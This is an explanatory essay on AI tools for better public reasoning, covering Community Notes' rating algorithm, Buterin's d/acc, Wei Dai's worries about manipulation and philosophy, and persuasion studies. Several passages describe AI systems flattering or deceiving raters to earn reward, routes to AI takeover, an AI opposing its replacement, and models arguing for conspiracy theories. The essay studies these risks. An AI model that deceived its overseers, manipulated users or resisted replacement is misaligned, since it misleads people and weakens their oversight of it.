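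Wei Dai has raised a more basic difficulty with improving AI's reasoning in these areas. Current AI learns fastest where it gets plenty of data and feedback, as in mathematics and coding, and lags in philosophy and long-term strategy, where it gets little. If the only way to close that gap is to make AI learn from much less data, as humans do, doing so could speed up AI in general. One of the idea's supporters agreed that something in this pattern would have to change. He suggested combining existing models into systems that reason better than any of them alone, or collecting examples of good reasoning on vague questions, though he had no ready examples of what such a collection might look like.

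David Mannheim, who also writes on AI risk, has pointed out that an AI system might have its own reason to oppose more powerful AI, because its successors would replace it. This motive makes the system more likely to warn against more powerful AI, but it also gives leaders who know about it grounds to discount the warning even when it is correct. An honest adviser might also not recommend restraint, because it might conclude that the danger is small or that slowing down would let someone worse win. People who are confident that a pause is right can't count on honest AI to agree with them, so the longtermist argument is a better reason to want sound advice than to expect that advice to favor a pause.

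### Leaders who ignore good advice

One objection to the whole case is that leaders already ignore much of the good advice they get. 80,000 Hours itself notes that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19. It accepts that people sometimes know about a problem and still don't act, or can't agree on a response.

Supporters can reply that bad decisions and unclear evidence are connected. Finnveden argues that people may prefer a convenient belief, and that ambiguity lets them hold it while still thinking themselves honest. He thinks most people fall between those whom no evidence could persuade and those who find the truth even when the evidence is murky. Clearer evidence makes it harder for this middle group to deceive themselves. A leader would find it harder to dismiss an AI adviser with a long public record of correct forecasts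 than one expert among many who disagree, particularly if the leader had endorsed the adviser's methods before hearing its conclusion.

The reply is convincing for some failures and not for others. Early in a pandemic the evidence is uncertain, and a trusted forecast could change what a health minister does that week. Climate change is a harder case, because governments continued to delay long after the main facts were clear. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts while everyone shares the benefit, so a better forecast does little to change the incentive. For this kind of problem, Forethought proposes separate tools for negotiating agreements and checking that the parties keep them. That is sensible, but it implies that epistemic tools alone would not be enough.

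People also have to want to know the truth. Oliver Sourbut, who helped run a workshop behind Forethought's 2026 article, commented that motivating people to seek accurate beliefs may be most of the task. When people feel threatened, or find the truth hard to establish, they tend to fall back on beliefs that keep them in good standing with their own side. Better checking tools would help when the truth is hard to establish, by making the effort to find it more rewarding. They would help less when people feel threatened, as many may when advanced AI arrives.

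The objection also affects how to read Finnveden's estimate, because he imagined a world in which people have well-calibrated beliefs, and a leader who dismisses an excellent warning doesn't have them. A project can build the tool and still fail to change any important belief. The case is therefore strongest for a decision-maker who is unsure about the danger, would act differently if she understood it, and already has some reason to trust the source. It is weak for one who understands the danger well enough and gains by ignoring it.

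## The defensive-acceleration case: tools no central authority controls

The longtermist case is mostly about what a few powerful people believe, but Vitalik Buterin worries more about how much power they have. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the fears both that AI will kill everyone and that it will create a totalitarian world government. Giving one organisation control of AI to prevent the first outcome could bring about the second. Through his programme, d/acc, he therefore looks for technology that protects people whether or not those in charge are good.

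### Defence without a protector

Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that decentralised and democratic societies do best where defence is easy, and offers Switzerland as a model. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest. So anyone who wants an open society has a reason to build things that help defenders more than attackers.

He tests the idea by dropping one part at a time. Decentralised technology with no concern for defence leaves the world exposed to catastrophe, or to someone who poses as a protector and never gives up the role. Defence under central control makes the centre a source of danger. For example, he blames "centralized epistemology" for the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne. If cautious people slow technology down, they lose its benefits and whoever cheats gets ahead.

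"Info defence" is one of four branches of the programme, alongside physical, biological and cyber defence. It covers social technology that helps communities stay together and argue well while someone is trying to mislead or divide them. Buterin's main example is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. For groups that already cooperate reasonably well, his example is pol.is, where participants vote on one another's short statements and software identifies those with support across different camps. He puts prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability, in both categories. He thinks very similar ideas underlie both kinds of tool. For instance, Community Notes and pol.is both look for agreement between people who usually disagree, but Community Notes has to do so while some participants are trying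 to cheat.

### How a note gets published

A contributor writes a short note about a post and cites a source. Other contributors rate the note "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", which the software records as 0, 0.5 or 1. It then tries to explain every rating as a sum of four terms, as *Community Notes by X* describes:

rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

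The baseline is the same for all ratings. The software estimates the other values together, choosing the combination that best reproduces the whole record of ratings. Nobody has to declare their politics. Two people who have rated many of the same notes in opposite ways get opposite viewpoint values, and Li and Bakker (2026) say in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these values align closely with left and right. X shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness value passes a threshold.

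In this made-up example, six equally generous people rate two notes. Note A says a politician always lies about crime. Note B says the photograph in a post was taken in another country in 2019.

| Rater | Viewpoint | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eva | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finn | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
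| Baseline + helpfulness | | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The two notes have equal plain averages, and Note A has more "helpful" ratings. But the formula can reproduce all of Note A's ratings with a level of 0.50 and a strong slant of −0.50, which together predict 1 for Ana's side and 0 for Eva's. Note B averages 0.625 from one side and 0.75 from the other, so it has hardly any slant and its level is 0.69. If the threshold lies between the two levels, only Note B appears.

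If 100 more people with Ana's viewpoint rate Note A "helpful", its plain average rises to 0.98, but its level stays at 0.50, because the extra ratings are only more evidence that one side likes it. To get it published, Ana's side would have to persuade people like Eva and Finn, or run accounts that had built up a record of rating notes the way Eva and Finn do.

The real system has further safeguards. It lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, and a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at the company that runs X. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, describes another filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, even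 if most are positive.

### Blocking is easier than publishing

A rule that requires both sides to agree also lets either side block a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The disputed post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and after about a day the note lost that status. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign worked. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by the same channel and one other.

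Notes also get blocked without any campaign against them. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) argues that the features that make the system credible also weaken it on polarising subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* gives examples. Users proposed more than a hundred notes on prominent posts falsely claiming that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, but only about 2 per cent had reached "helpful" status when the bot's builder checked. The bot's own notes on body odour did well, while those on the safety of COVID vaccines got a hostile reception. The same article cites a July study of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries, which found that the system struggled to surface corrections on polarising subjects and traced this to the algorithm's design.

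The notes that do appear seem to be accurate and effective. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. But Community Notes publishes cautiously and misses a great deal. About 87 per cent of proposed notes never get a verdict, so a reader can't take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true.

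### AI writers, human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models should help write notes while only humans rate them. X has worked this way since September 2025, when it admitted the first AI writer. Outside developers can enter their own AI writers, which may submit more notes if their earlier ones do well. An AI writer can submit 50 notes a day if the share of its notes that succeed exceeds the share that raters reject by about 10 percentage points, and 500 a day if the difference is 20 points.

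AI writers soon outperformed the average human. Purnell found that between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0 per cent of AI notes reached the public, against 8.9 per cent of human ones. The two groups don't write about the same posts, so Li and Bakker entered their own AI writer for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. People on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average. The advantage was about ten percentage points in the centre and shrank towards the extremes, especially on the right. These results measure raters' approval, which is related to accuracy but not the same as it.

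By June 2026, a single program, the Community Writer, was writing 52 per cent of the notes that X showed to the public. It belongs to X's parent company. It predicts which posts could attract a successful note, drafts one using versions of the company's Grok model, discards weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of published notes, by humans and AI together, was 86 per cent higher one year after AI writers arrived. Among posts with a published note, 42 per cent had no note proposed by a human and 30 per cent had none proposed by an AI.

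This is a problem for anyone who admires Community Notes because nobody controls it. In May, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* warned that a tiny group of "hobbyists and researchers" was gaining power over the system, but the June figures suggest that the platform's owner holds most of that power. The company has published the program's code, and the program uses the same public interface as its competitors. However, Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Elon Musk has said he worked to make Grok "less woke", and raises the concern that it will spread falsehoods on his favourite issues. The larger risk is probably in which posts the program passes over, because raters can reject a slanted note but can't approve one that nobody wrote.

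The submission limits may also push writers away from hard subjects. The election bot's builder began covering health because a writer that specialises in contentious claims struggles to earn a larger allowance. Any AI writer faces the same difficulty, whatever its owner's politics.

Human participation is therefore an important safeguard, but the evidence on how well it is holding up is mixed. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reported in October 2025 that the number of active authors had mostly declined that year. Purnell found that the number of human notes then stayed fairly steady until March 2026. X has also tried joint notes, in which Grok revises a draft in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions improved the notes,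 but that joint notes reached the public less often than notes by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

### Public tools or private advisers

Buterin and the longtermists both want people to reason better before dangerous AI arrives, but they would give the tools to different people. Finnveden most wants governments and leading AI companies to be well informed. Buterin objects to any small elite deciding "what is true, false, good or evil on behalf of everyone". Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his 2023 essay as favouring an open-source movement over closed corporations and venture capital funds.

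The disagreement depends partly on whether the main danger is leaders' ignorance or their power. A private AI adviser would help a well-meaning minister avoid a disaster, but it would also make an aspiring autocrat more effective. Public tools avoid this problem but may not reach the decisions that matter most to longtermists. Volunteers can check the date of a photograph, but they don't have the evidence to tell a company's directors whether an unreleased model is safe. A forecasting system that published its methods and results could satisfy both camps. Finnveden's hope that rival institutions will get good advice at about the same time is close to Buterin's position.

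Buterin and some longtermists also differ over how independent the AI should be. Some longtermists imagine an adviser with enough strategic judgement to warn its makers against building a successor. Buterin wants people to build "AI-as-tools" for now, and later to link humans and machines ever more tightly, until superintelligence is a combination of the two. For the near term, he describes AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. In "deep funding", his scheme for paying for projects that benefit everyone, competing AI models estimate how much each project contributed to others. Human jurors judge a small random sample of the comparisons, and the scheme uses the mix of models that best fits their answers. Community Notes divides the work between humans and AI in a similar way. This division makes the AI easier to correct, but limits the system to questions that humans can judge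 reliably.

### The problem of short timelines

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said there would be time to build all these defences if strong AI were fifty years away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they argued, speeding up good technology won't be enough, and governments must also slow dangerous technology. Buterin conceded that his 2023 essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals. In January 2025 he set out what he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

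His first choice is legal liability, which would let people sue when AI causes harm. He prefers it to detailed rules, which he thinks go out of date quickly. A failed California bill, for example, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what the AI does, and then the companies that offer or develop it. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. But he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and he admits liability wouldn't apply to them.

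If he were convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. New industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shuts it down unless three signatures arrive each week from major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, which would make it hard to exempt a favoured army or company. The scheme would not cover consumer computers. He argues that a year of everyone treating the problem as an emergency could achieve as much as a century of complacency.

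Buterin's design is a large concession for a programme built on distrust of central authority. The hardware needs signatures from three bodies, so any one of them could shut it down everywhere. The design stops them from choosing whom to shut down, but it still relies on them to act on good evidence and resist pressure from governments. They would need sound forecasts and trustworthy advice, so even the d/acc version of the strategy depends on a few well-informed decision-makers.

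Both measures are meant to buy time for defence. Buterin calls them temporary stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. An AI could take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Buterin sees info defence as the answer to persuasion, but Wei Dai doubts that AI will favour the defender in that area.

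### Whether there is time to correct mistakes

A further objection is that the history behind Buterin's optimism may not apply to superintelligent AI. His 2023 essay cited smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as problems that technology caused and later technology or policy fixed. In each case people had years to notice the harm and respond. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI killed or disempowered everyone, nobody could correct it. Community Notes also works after the event. Purnell found that notes that got a verdict typically waited about six hours for it, a delay that is tolerable for a false rumour but makes the notes useless against an irreversible decision.

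The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead a dangerous AI could get. If extra computing power brings diminishing returns, an escaped system might be only somewhat more capable than the ones people still control. Those people would have most of the computers and weapons, and could recover from the mistake. If one breakthrough makes the next much easier, the leading system pulls far ahead and people may not be able to recover from the first mistake. Buterin raised this possibility himself in the 80,000 Hours interview, and doubted that competitors would stay close together. His pause scheme is a partial answer because the signatories could act on warning signs before a catastrophe, but it would fail if there were no warning signs or if governments had not installed the chips in time.

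## The pessimist case: AI may help persuasion and technology more than wisdom

Buterin's plan for info defence assumes that technology can favour people trying to resist manipulation. Wei Dai fears that AI will favour the manipulators. He also expects it to speed up science and engineering more than the philosophy needed to use new inventions wisely. If he is right, the protective tools that supporters of epistemic AI want first will tend to arrive last. He bases his case on reasoning about how AI systems learn and offers no experiments.

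### Why manipulation is easier to train

Suppose a betting company wants a chatbot that makes people gamble more. The chatbot tries many approaches on many users, the company records who places bets, and training strengthens the approaches that led to bets. Dai calls manipulation a straightforward optimisation problem because the manipulator can check whether the target's beliefs or behaviour have changed.

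Training an AI to protect those users is harder. A filter that blocked every message that changed someone's mind would also block good arguments and important news. The developer needs a way to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and Dai thinks it is unclear how to do that. People could cut off all outside contact, even with other humans, who might be repeating an AI's message. But they would lose the conversations through which their moral views develop.

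Dai thinks the contest also favours people with simple aims. An owner who wants only money can tell an AI exactly what to protect and promote, but one who is unsure what is right and wants to stay open to good arguments can't give such clear instructions.

A well-meaning AI could do similar damage by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, inputs that exploit a weakness and produce badly wrong outputs. Dai suspects that human values have similar weaknesses. An AI that tries to work out what someone most wants may end up searching for these weaknesses, and could produce a moral argument that is extremely persuasive and wrong. Another researcher objected that people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when something is wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, but doubted that this check would withstand much stronger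 pressure. Cults and conspiracy theories already get past this check with only human effort.

This argument shows that manipulation is easier to train, but not how easily people are persuaded. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden cites a test in which AI models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. He also suggests that defenders measure whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with an AI. This requires someone to know the right answers, so it works for settled facts but not for contested values. Dai's asymmetry is probably strongest on questions where nobody knows the right answers.

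### Why technology may outrun philosophy

Dai's other argument also concerns the lack of a way to check answers. Philosophers can't test whether a digital mind can suffer the way engineers can test whether a battery holds its charge, so developers have much less to train an AI on in philosophy. People might therefore learn to create such minds long before they know how to treat them.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. It may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is very slow. Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof, whereas philosophers can keep answering one another's objections for centuries without knowing whether they have already reached the right answer.

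Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, judging existing ones, and gradually changing how we do both as we learn. He thinks an AI might learn to imitate the judging fairly well. Proposing is harder to learn because there are few examples to train on, and the gradual change happens inside people's heads, where developers can't observe it. Developers could train an AI judge and then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai grants that this could work, but he sees no way to be confident that leaving out the other two activities won't lead to disaster.

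*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to image generators' difficulty with hands. Image generators at the time often drew hands with four or six fingers, partly because good pictures of hands made up little of their training data. Good philosophy is scarce in training data too, and the problem is harder to fix. Developers can take more photographs of hands, and anyone can spot a sixth finger, but nobody can produce good philosophy so easily or quickly recognise whether an AI's philosophy has improved.

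One objection is that technology also depends on slow, expensive experiments, while much philosophical writing is freely available online. Dai replied that even occasional contact with reality keeps technological research from going badly wrong, so developers can push AI much harder there. A recent Forethought essay by James Tillman gives some support to Dai's view. Tillman expects extra computing power to help most on tasks where an AI can easily recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. He also expects the benefit to spread to other fields as AI systems get better at detecting subtle progress, which would narrow the gap between fields.

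In the comments on Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. He pointed out that humans already do technology better than philosophy, so Dai needs to show that the gap will grow faster with AI than without it. Shah thought the gap might shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so may have left more room for improvement there, though he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Dai answered that the obvious ways of using machine learning for philosophy are risky, and that companies may spend more on technical ability because customers will pay for it. The point about spending is more convincing, since it holds even if philosophy is no harder than technology for AI to learn.

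### How an adviser learns to please

Comparing two products shows how the problem arises in training. A developer asks a coding assistant for a program that sorts dates, runs each attempt against a set of tests, and rewards the attempts that pass. The assistant may find a loophole in a weak test, but the program will then fail in use, and the developer can add a better test.

Suppose a user asks an AI adviser on conceptual questions whether it would be wrong to switch off an AI system that claims to be afraid. The adviser could give a tidy answer that distinguishes feeling fear from imitating it and concludes that the worry is confused. A more honest answer would explain that the question combines several others, including whether the system feels anything and whether its words are evidence that it does, and that nobody can yet settle them. Many users would find the tidy answer more helpful.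 If the developer trains the adviser on their ratings, it will give more answers like that, and the mistake will not be exposed by a program crashing, as some coding errors are.

A made-up calculation shows how little of the improvement might be real. Suppose each rating is the sum of how much an answer clarifies and how much it pleases. Suppose also that the two vary independently, each following a bell curve, and that pleasingness varies three times as widely. Among answers rated ten points above average, the expected gain in clarity is

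10 × 1² / (1² + 3²) = 1 point

The other nine points come from pleasing the user. If pleasing answers also tend to be less clarifying, clarity can fall as ratings rise.

Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a more alarming version, in which a capable model under training understands that its human raters make systematic errors and deliberately deceives them because this earns higher scores. The adviser in the example could mislead people without this understanding, because training alone can favour misleading answers.

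Forethought accepts this worry. It counts epistemic misalignment as one of the two biggest risks of rapid progress in epistemic AI, and says coding systems are so good partly because they have access to ground truth. It expects most epistemic tools to become fairly useful without trouble, because they can rely on the general good sense of the underlying models, but thinks making them excellent will be harder. A tool may stay mediocre if developers have no measure of its quality. But if they use a powerful training method with a slightly wrong measure, the tool can become very convincing while leading people away from the truth.

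Human judges can catch some of these errors, but their time becomes relatively expensive as AI does more of the development. AI judges are cheaper, but someone has to ensure that small errors in the first judges shrink from one generation to the next. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution, but it still wants people to build the tools and study how to keep them accurate.

Dai thinks almost nobody trusts AI with philosophy today, but he worries about what happens if AI seems to improve at it more than it really does. Training on users' ratings could cause this, so today's distrust is a poor guarantee that people will notice when an AI is bad at philosophy and refuse to trust it with important decisions.

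### When people have reasons not to know

Oliver Sourbut's point that people must want accurate beliefs applies even to a perfect tool. He treats good public reasoning as roughly the product of how much people try to understand and how well they can. Epistemic tools mainly improve people's ability, and doubling that ability achieves little if few people are trying.

When people feel threatened, loyalty can matter more to them than accuracy. For example, a party official might learn from a source-tracing tool that her leader's claim of a stolen election began with a misread spreadsheet. If she tells others, she may lose her job and her friends, and the tool does nothing to make up for those losses. The leader can also exaggerate outside threats to make loyalty feel more urgent, and the party can treat anyone who checks its claims as a traitor.

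Dai extends this beyond factual disputes. He thinks morality is largely a status game, in which people adopt values partly to gain standing with others. Admitting this lowers a person's status, so people rarely discuss it, and he suspects that technical or philosophical advances may not fix the problem. That would limit how much even an AI that had learned to do philosophy well could help.

The objection is weaker where people have given up on finding the truth because it is hard, since easy, reliable checking could get them to try again. Sourbut notes that a flood of fakes can work without convincing anyone, because people correctly conclude that they can't tell what is true. Private access may also help, since a minister can learn that her party is wrong without announcing it. But neither easier checking nor privacy helps much if she gains by staying ignorant, or if her allies punish her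 for acting on what she learns.

### Forecasts as a laboratory

The most concrete reply to the ground-truth problem is to learn which methods work on questions whose answers can be checked, then use those methods elsewhere. Finnveden proposes doing this with forecasts. For events in tomorrow's newspaper, his software for writing questions automatically would supply enough data for a model to learn patterns that nobody can explain. For events one to twelve months away, there would be less data, but researchers could still instruct different systems to reason in different ways and see which did best. For events more than a year away, he expects no results to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback.

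Researchers would use the medium-range forecasts to learn how to judge the long-range ones. They might find that arguments from analogy usually fail, or that people forecast better when an AI shows them opposing arguments, and then use those findings to give feedback on long-range forecasts. Finnveden wants the findings in a form people can understand, because researchers who have only a 100,000-word prompt that happens to work have little basis for guessing whether it will still work on a ten-year question.

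He also wants to test whether people can detect deliberate deception. A "red team" would make an AI as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether the people it advised noticed or accepted terrible forecasts. If people accepted the forecasts, everyone should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead people about long-range questions. The test would give defenders against manipulation something to measure, which they lack according to Dai's first argument.

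Models trained only on old data could let researchers test forecasts over longer periods, perhaps even 30 years, and score them at once. Finnveden warns that keeping later information out of the data is surprisingly difficult, because websites change old articles in ways that reveal later events. Halawi and colleagues dealt with the problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which left out most of the web. Models with data cutoffs a century or more ago would probably need artificial training text, and the modern models that write it might leak their own knowledge into it.

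The approach is promising for questions such as how quickly a technology will spread. It is less reliable for unprecedented events, because a method that predicts elections and product launches may fail when AI systems start redesigning one another. Forethought itself warns that very long-range forecasts may suffer from epistemic misalignment even when the questions are perfectly precise. Future events also won't settle moral questions, such as whether it was right to give a digital mind a vote.

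### Checking arguments and sources

Scalable oversight methods let people check AI work they couldn't have done or judged unaided. These methods could help answer some questions that forecasting can't. For example, an AI might break a long policy argument into small steps, and people would check a sample of them. They could then accept conclusions whose steps held up and distrust unsupported claims. Finnveden expects such methods to help most where feedback is poor.

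These methods suit a budget or a legal analysis better than moral philosophy. A philosophical argument can go wrong because of a consideration nobody has thought of, which checking each stated step won't reveal. Dai made a similar point when someone suggested comparing AI models of philosophy with human reasoning. The models might fail on a class of problems that nobody would test for, because people don't yet know it exists.

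Tools that trace sources avoid much of this difficulty for factual claims, because a court record or dataset is harder to fake than a convincing paragraph. They can show that a source is missing without a general definition of manipulation. They help much less against someone who cites true facts selectively, or who argues about values without citing facts.

Forethought also suggests that AI could make misinformation trackers harder to trust. Building a good tracker now takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over the work, computing power becomes the main requirement, and irresponsible organisations can buy that too. Forethought sees this as a reason to start early and to make the trackers open to inspection.

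### Whether AI could learn philosophy anyway

The most direct reply to Dai's pessimism about philosophy is *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) by Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who was then a visiting scholar at Forethought. The blogger sees perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they became able to do philosophy, so AI might also acquire the ability as it becomes more intelligent. This is a good reason to think it possible, but Dai has replied to a similar argument that relying on it is risky, because nobody understands how humans acquired the ability or how to tell whether an AI has it.

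Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The ladder works only if each judge can recognise philosophy better than its own. People often can, since they can admire a great philosopher without being one. But in a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. The process might also produce excellent Kantian and utilitarian systems that never agree.

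Carl Shulman's plan resembles Finnveden's laboratory. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason differently, for example by giving more weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about philosophy. This should help if good reasoning is much the same in every field. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that morality may depend on having the right starting intuitions, which success in physics wouldn't guarantee. Agreement between the systems would be encouraging but might only reflect similar training data.

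### The questions still without an answer

Protection is weakest for moral and philosophical questions and against persuasion that works by changing people's values. Unprecedented strategic questions are somewhat better protected, because people can test parts of the reasoning even if they can't score the conclusion. Factual claims and forecasts of up to about a year are reasonably well protected. The motivation problem can affect all of these subjects, and better training methods do little to solve it.

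This is a problem for the longtermist case, because several of its most important examples, such as the rights of AI systems and the division of resources in space, are largely moral questions. A tool that people can test might help leaders avoid an AI takeover but give them no reliable guidance on what to do afterwards.

Dai lists several ways to avoid building the future on bad philosophy. They include working out how philosophical reasoning operates before relying on AI, and stopping technological progress for a "long reflection" that might last thousands of years. People could also use AI systems that protect their users' ability to keep thinking, though those systems would need the defence against manipulation that Dai finds missing. He expects something to go wrong on each route, but sees a significant chance that a fairly good future requires much less philosophical progress than he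 fears. Leaders have good reason to postpone irreversible decisions until someone can show that an AI adviser is reliable on these questions.

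## Telling tools that help people think from tools that persuade or replace judgement

Anyone who wants to speed up good epistemic tools has to be able to recognise one. Suppose a city councillor must vote on a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. She talks it over with an AI adviser and ends up in favour. Her change of mind doesn't reveal whether the adviser helped her think, talked her round or did the thinking for her. Five questions would help to settle that:

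- Does the adviser convince people of true claims more readily than false ones? Researchers could have it tell one group that a similar charge cut traffic in a neighbouring city, and tell another group that it didn't. If both groups believed it equally, its success with the councillor would be no evidence that it was right.
- Can she check its reasons? A link to the neighbouring city's traffic counts would let her. A confident summary of "the research" would not.
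- Does she judge better afterwards, even without it? She could predict the effects of a charge in a third city with the adviser switched off, and researchers could compare her answers with those of councillors who had never used it.
- Would she endorse its influence if she knew all about it? If the maker of the toll cameras had paid for the adviser to stress the benefits, she would probably feel cheated.
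- Does it tell different audiences the same thing? A shopkeeper and a cyclist should get the same forecast for trade and traffic, even if the adviser explains it to them differently.

An adviser can pass some of these tests and still mislead people, for example by telling everyone the same falsehood or by offering only checkable facts that all favour one side. Two of the tests, whether the adviser's claims are true and whether it improves people's judgement, need a known right answer. For a question without one, such as whether it is fair to charge a cleaner as much as a banker, researchers can only test whether the adviser is open, consistent and easy to check.

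### Finnveden's three contrasts

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden approaches the problem by comparing AI's abilities. He makes three comparisons, and in each he wants AI's epistemic abilities to be high relative to certain other abilities.

One way to tell these tools apart is to measure asymmetric persuasion, which compares how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. Another is to separate abilities used to understand the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) from those used to build new technology (coding, AI research, biological research and robotics). This contrast helps a funder choose which abilities to advance, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI adviser is honest. A system that understands voters well could help a campaign manipulate them.

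The remaining contrast is between knowledge that people can draw out of an AI and knowledge that only the AI can use. Finnveden imagines an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting ideas about the world, but its developers would see only a list of predicted prices. He thinks a takeover becomes more likely if an AI can use such knowledge for its own goals and people can't use it for theirs, because the AI then has powers they lack and can surprise them.

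He thinks the gap would do harm even without any risk of takeover. People would get AI's full help with goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, and much less help with goals that are hard to measure, such as persuading them only of what is true. The councillor has this problem if her adviser has worked out which streets will be congested but only recommends that she vote yes.

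Finnveden expects scalable oversight to help with all three, partly because it would let people draw out more of what an AI knows.

### A score for asymmetric persuasion

Asymmetric persuasion is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers ask people how strongly they believe a claim, from 0 to 100, before and after an AI argues for it. Then

asymmetry = mean shift towards true claims − mean shift towards false claims

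Suppose the councillor's adviser raises people's belief in two true claims by 12 and 8 points, and in two false claims by 7 and 5. The means are 10 and 6, so its score is +4. A score of zero would mean the adviser was equally persuasive whether or not it was right.

Now suppose a rival adviser moves people 24 points towards true claims and 18 towards false ones. Its score is higher, at +6, but it does three times as much damage whenever it argues for something false. If only 30 per cent of the claims it argues for are true, the average movement towards the truth is

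0.3 × 24 − 0.7 × 18 = −5.4 points

The same calculation for the first adviser gives −1.2. A buyer who looks only at the asymmetry score would therefore choose the more harmful product. She also needs to know how persuasive each adviser is overall and how often it argues for the truth.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Much of the hope for persuasive AI comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that particular evidence, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and by 12.3 points more in another. In the first study, the effect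 hadn't faded two months later.

These figures come from the original manuscript. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the data, leaving samples of 748 and 1,346 people, and still estimated the reduction at about 20 per cent. Later work supports the basic finding. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in conspiracy theories about health also fell.

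The psychologist Robbie Sutton welcomed the original study but argued in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the psychological needs behind conspiracy beliefs remain. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first study, about 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale.

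The more serious gap for an asymmetry score is that the AI argued only against the theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so an AI arguing against a theory was usually arguing for the truth. The last column below applies the formula to the results.

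| Model | Shift away from the theory | Shift towards the theory | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
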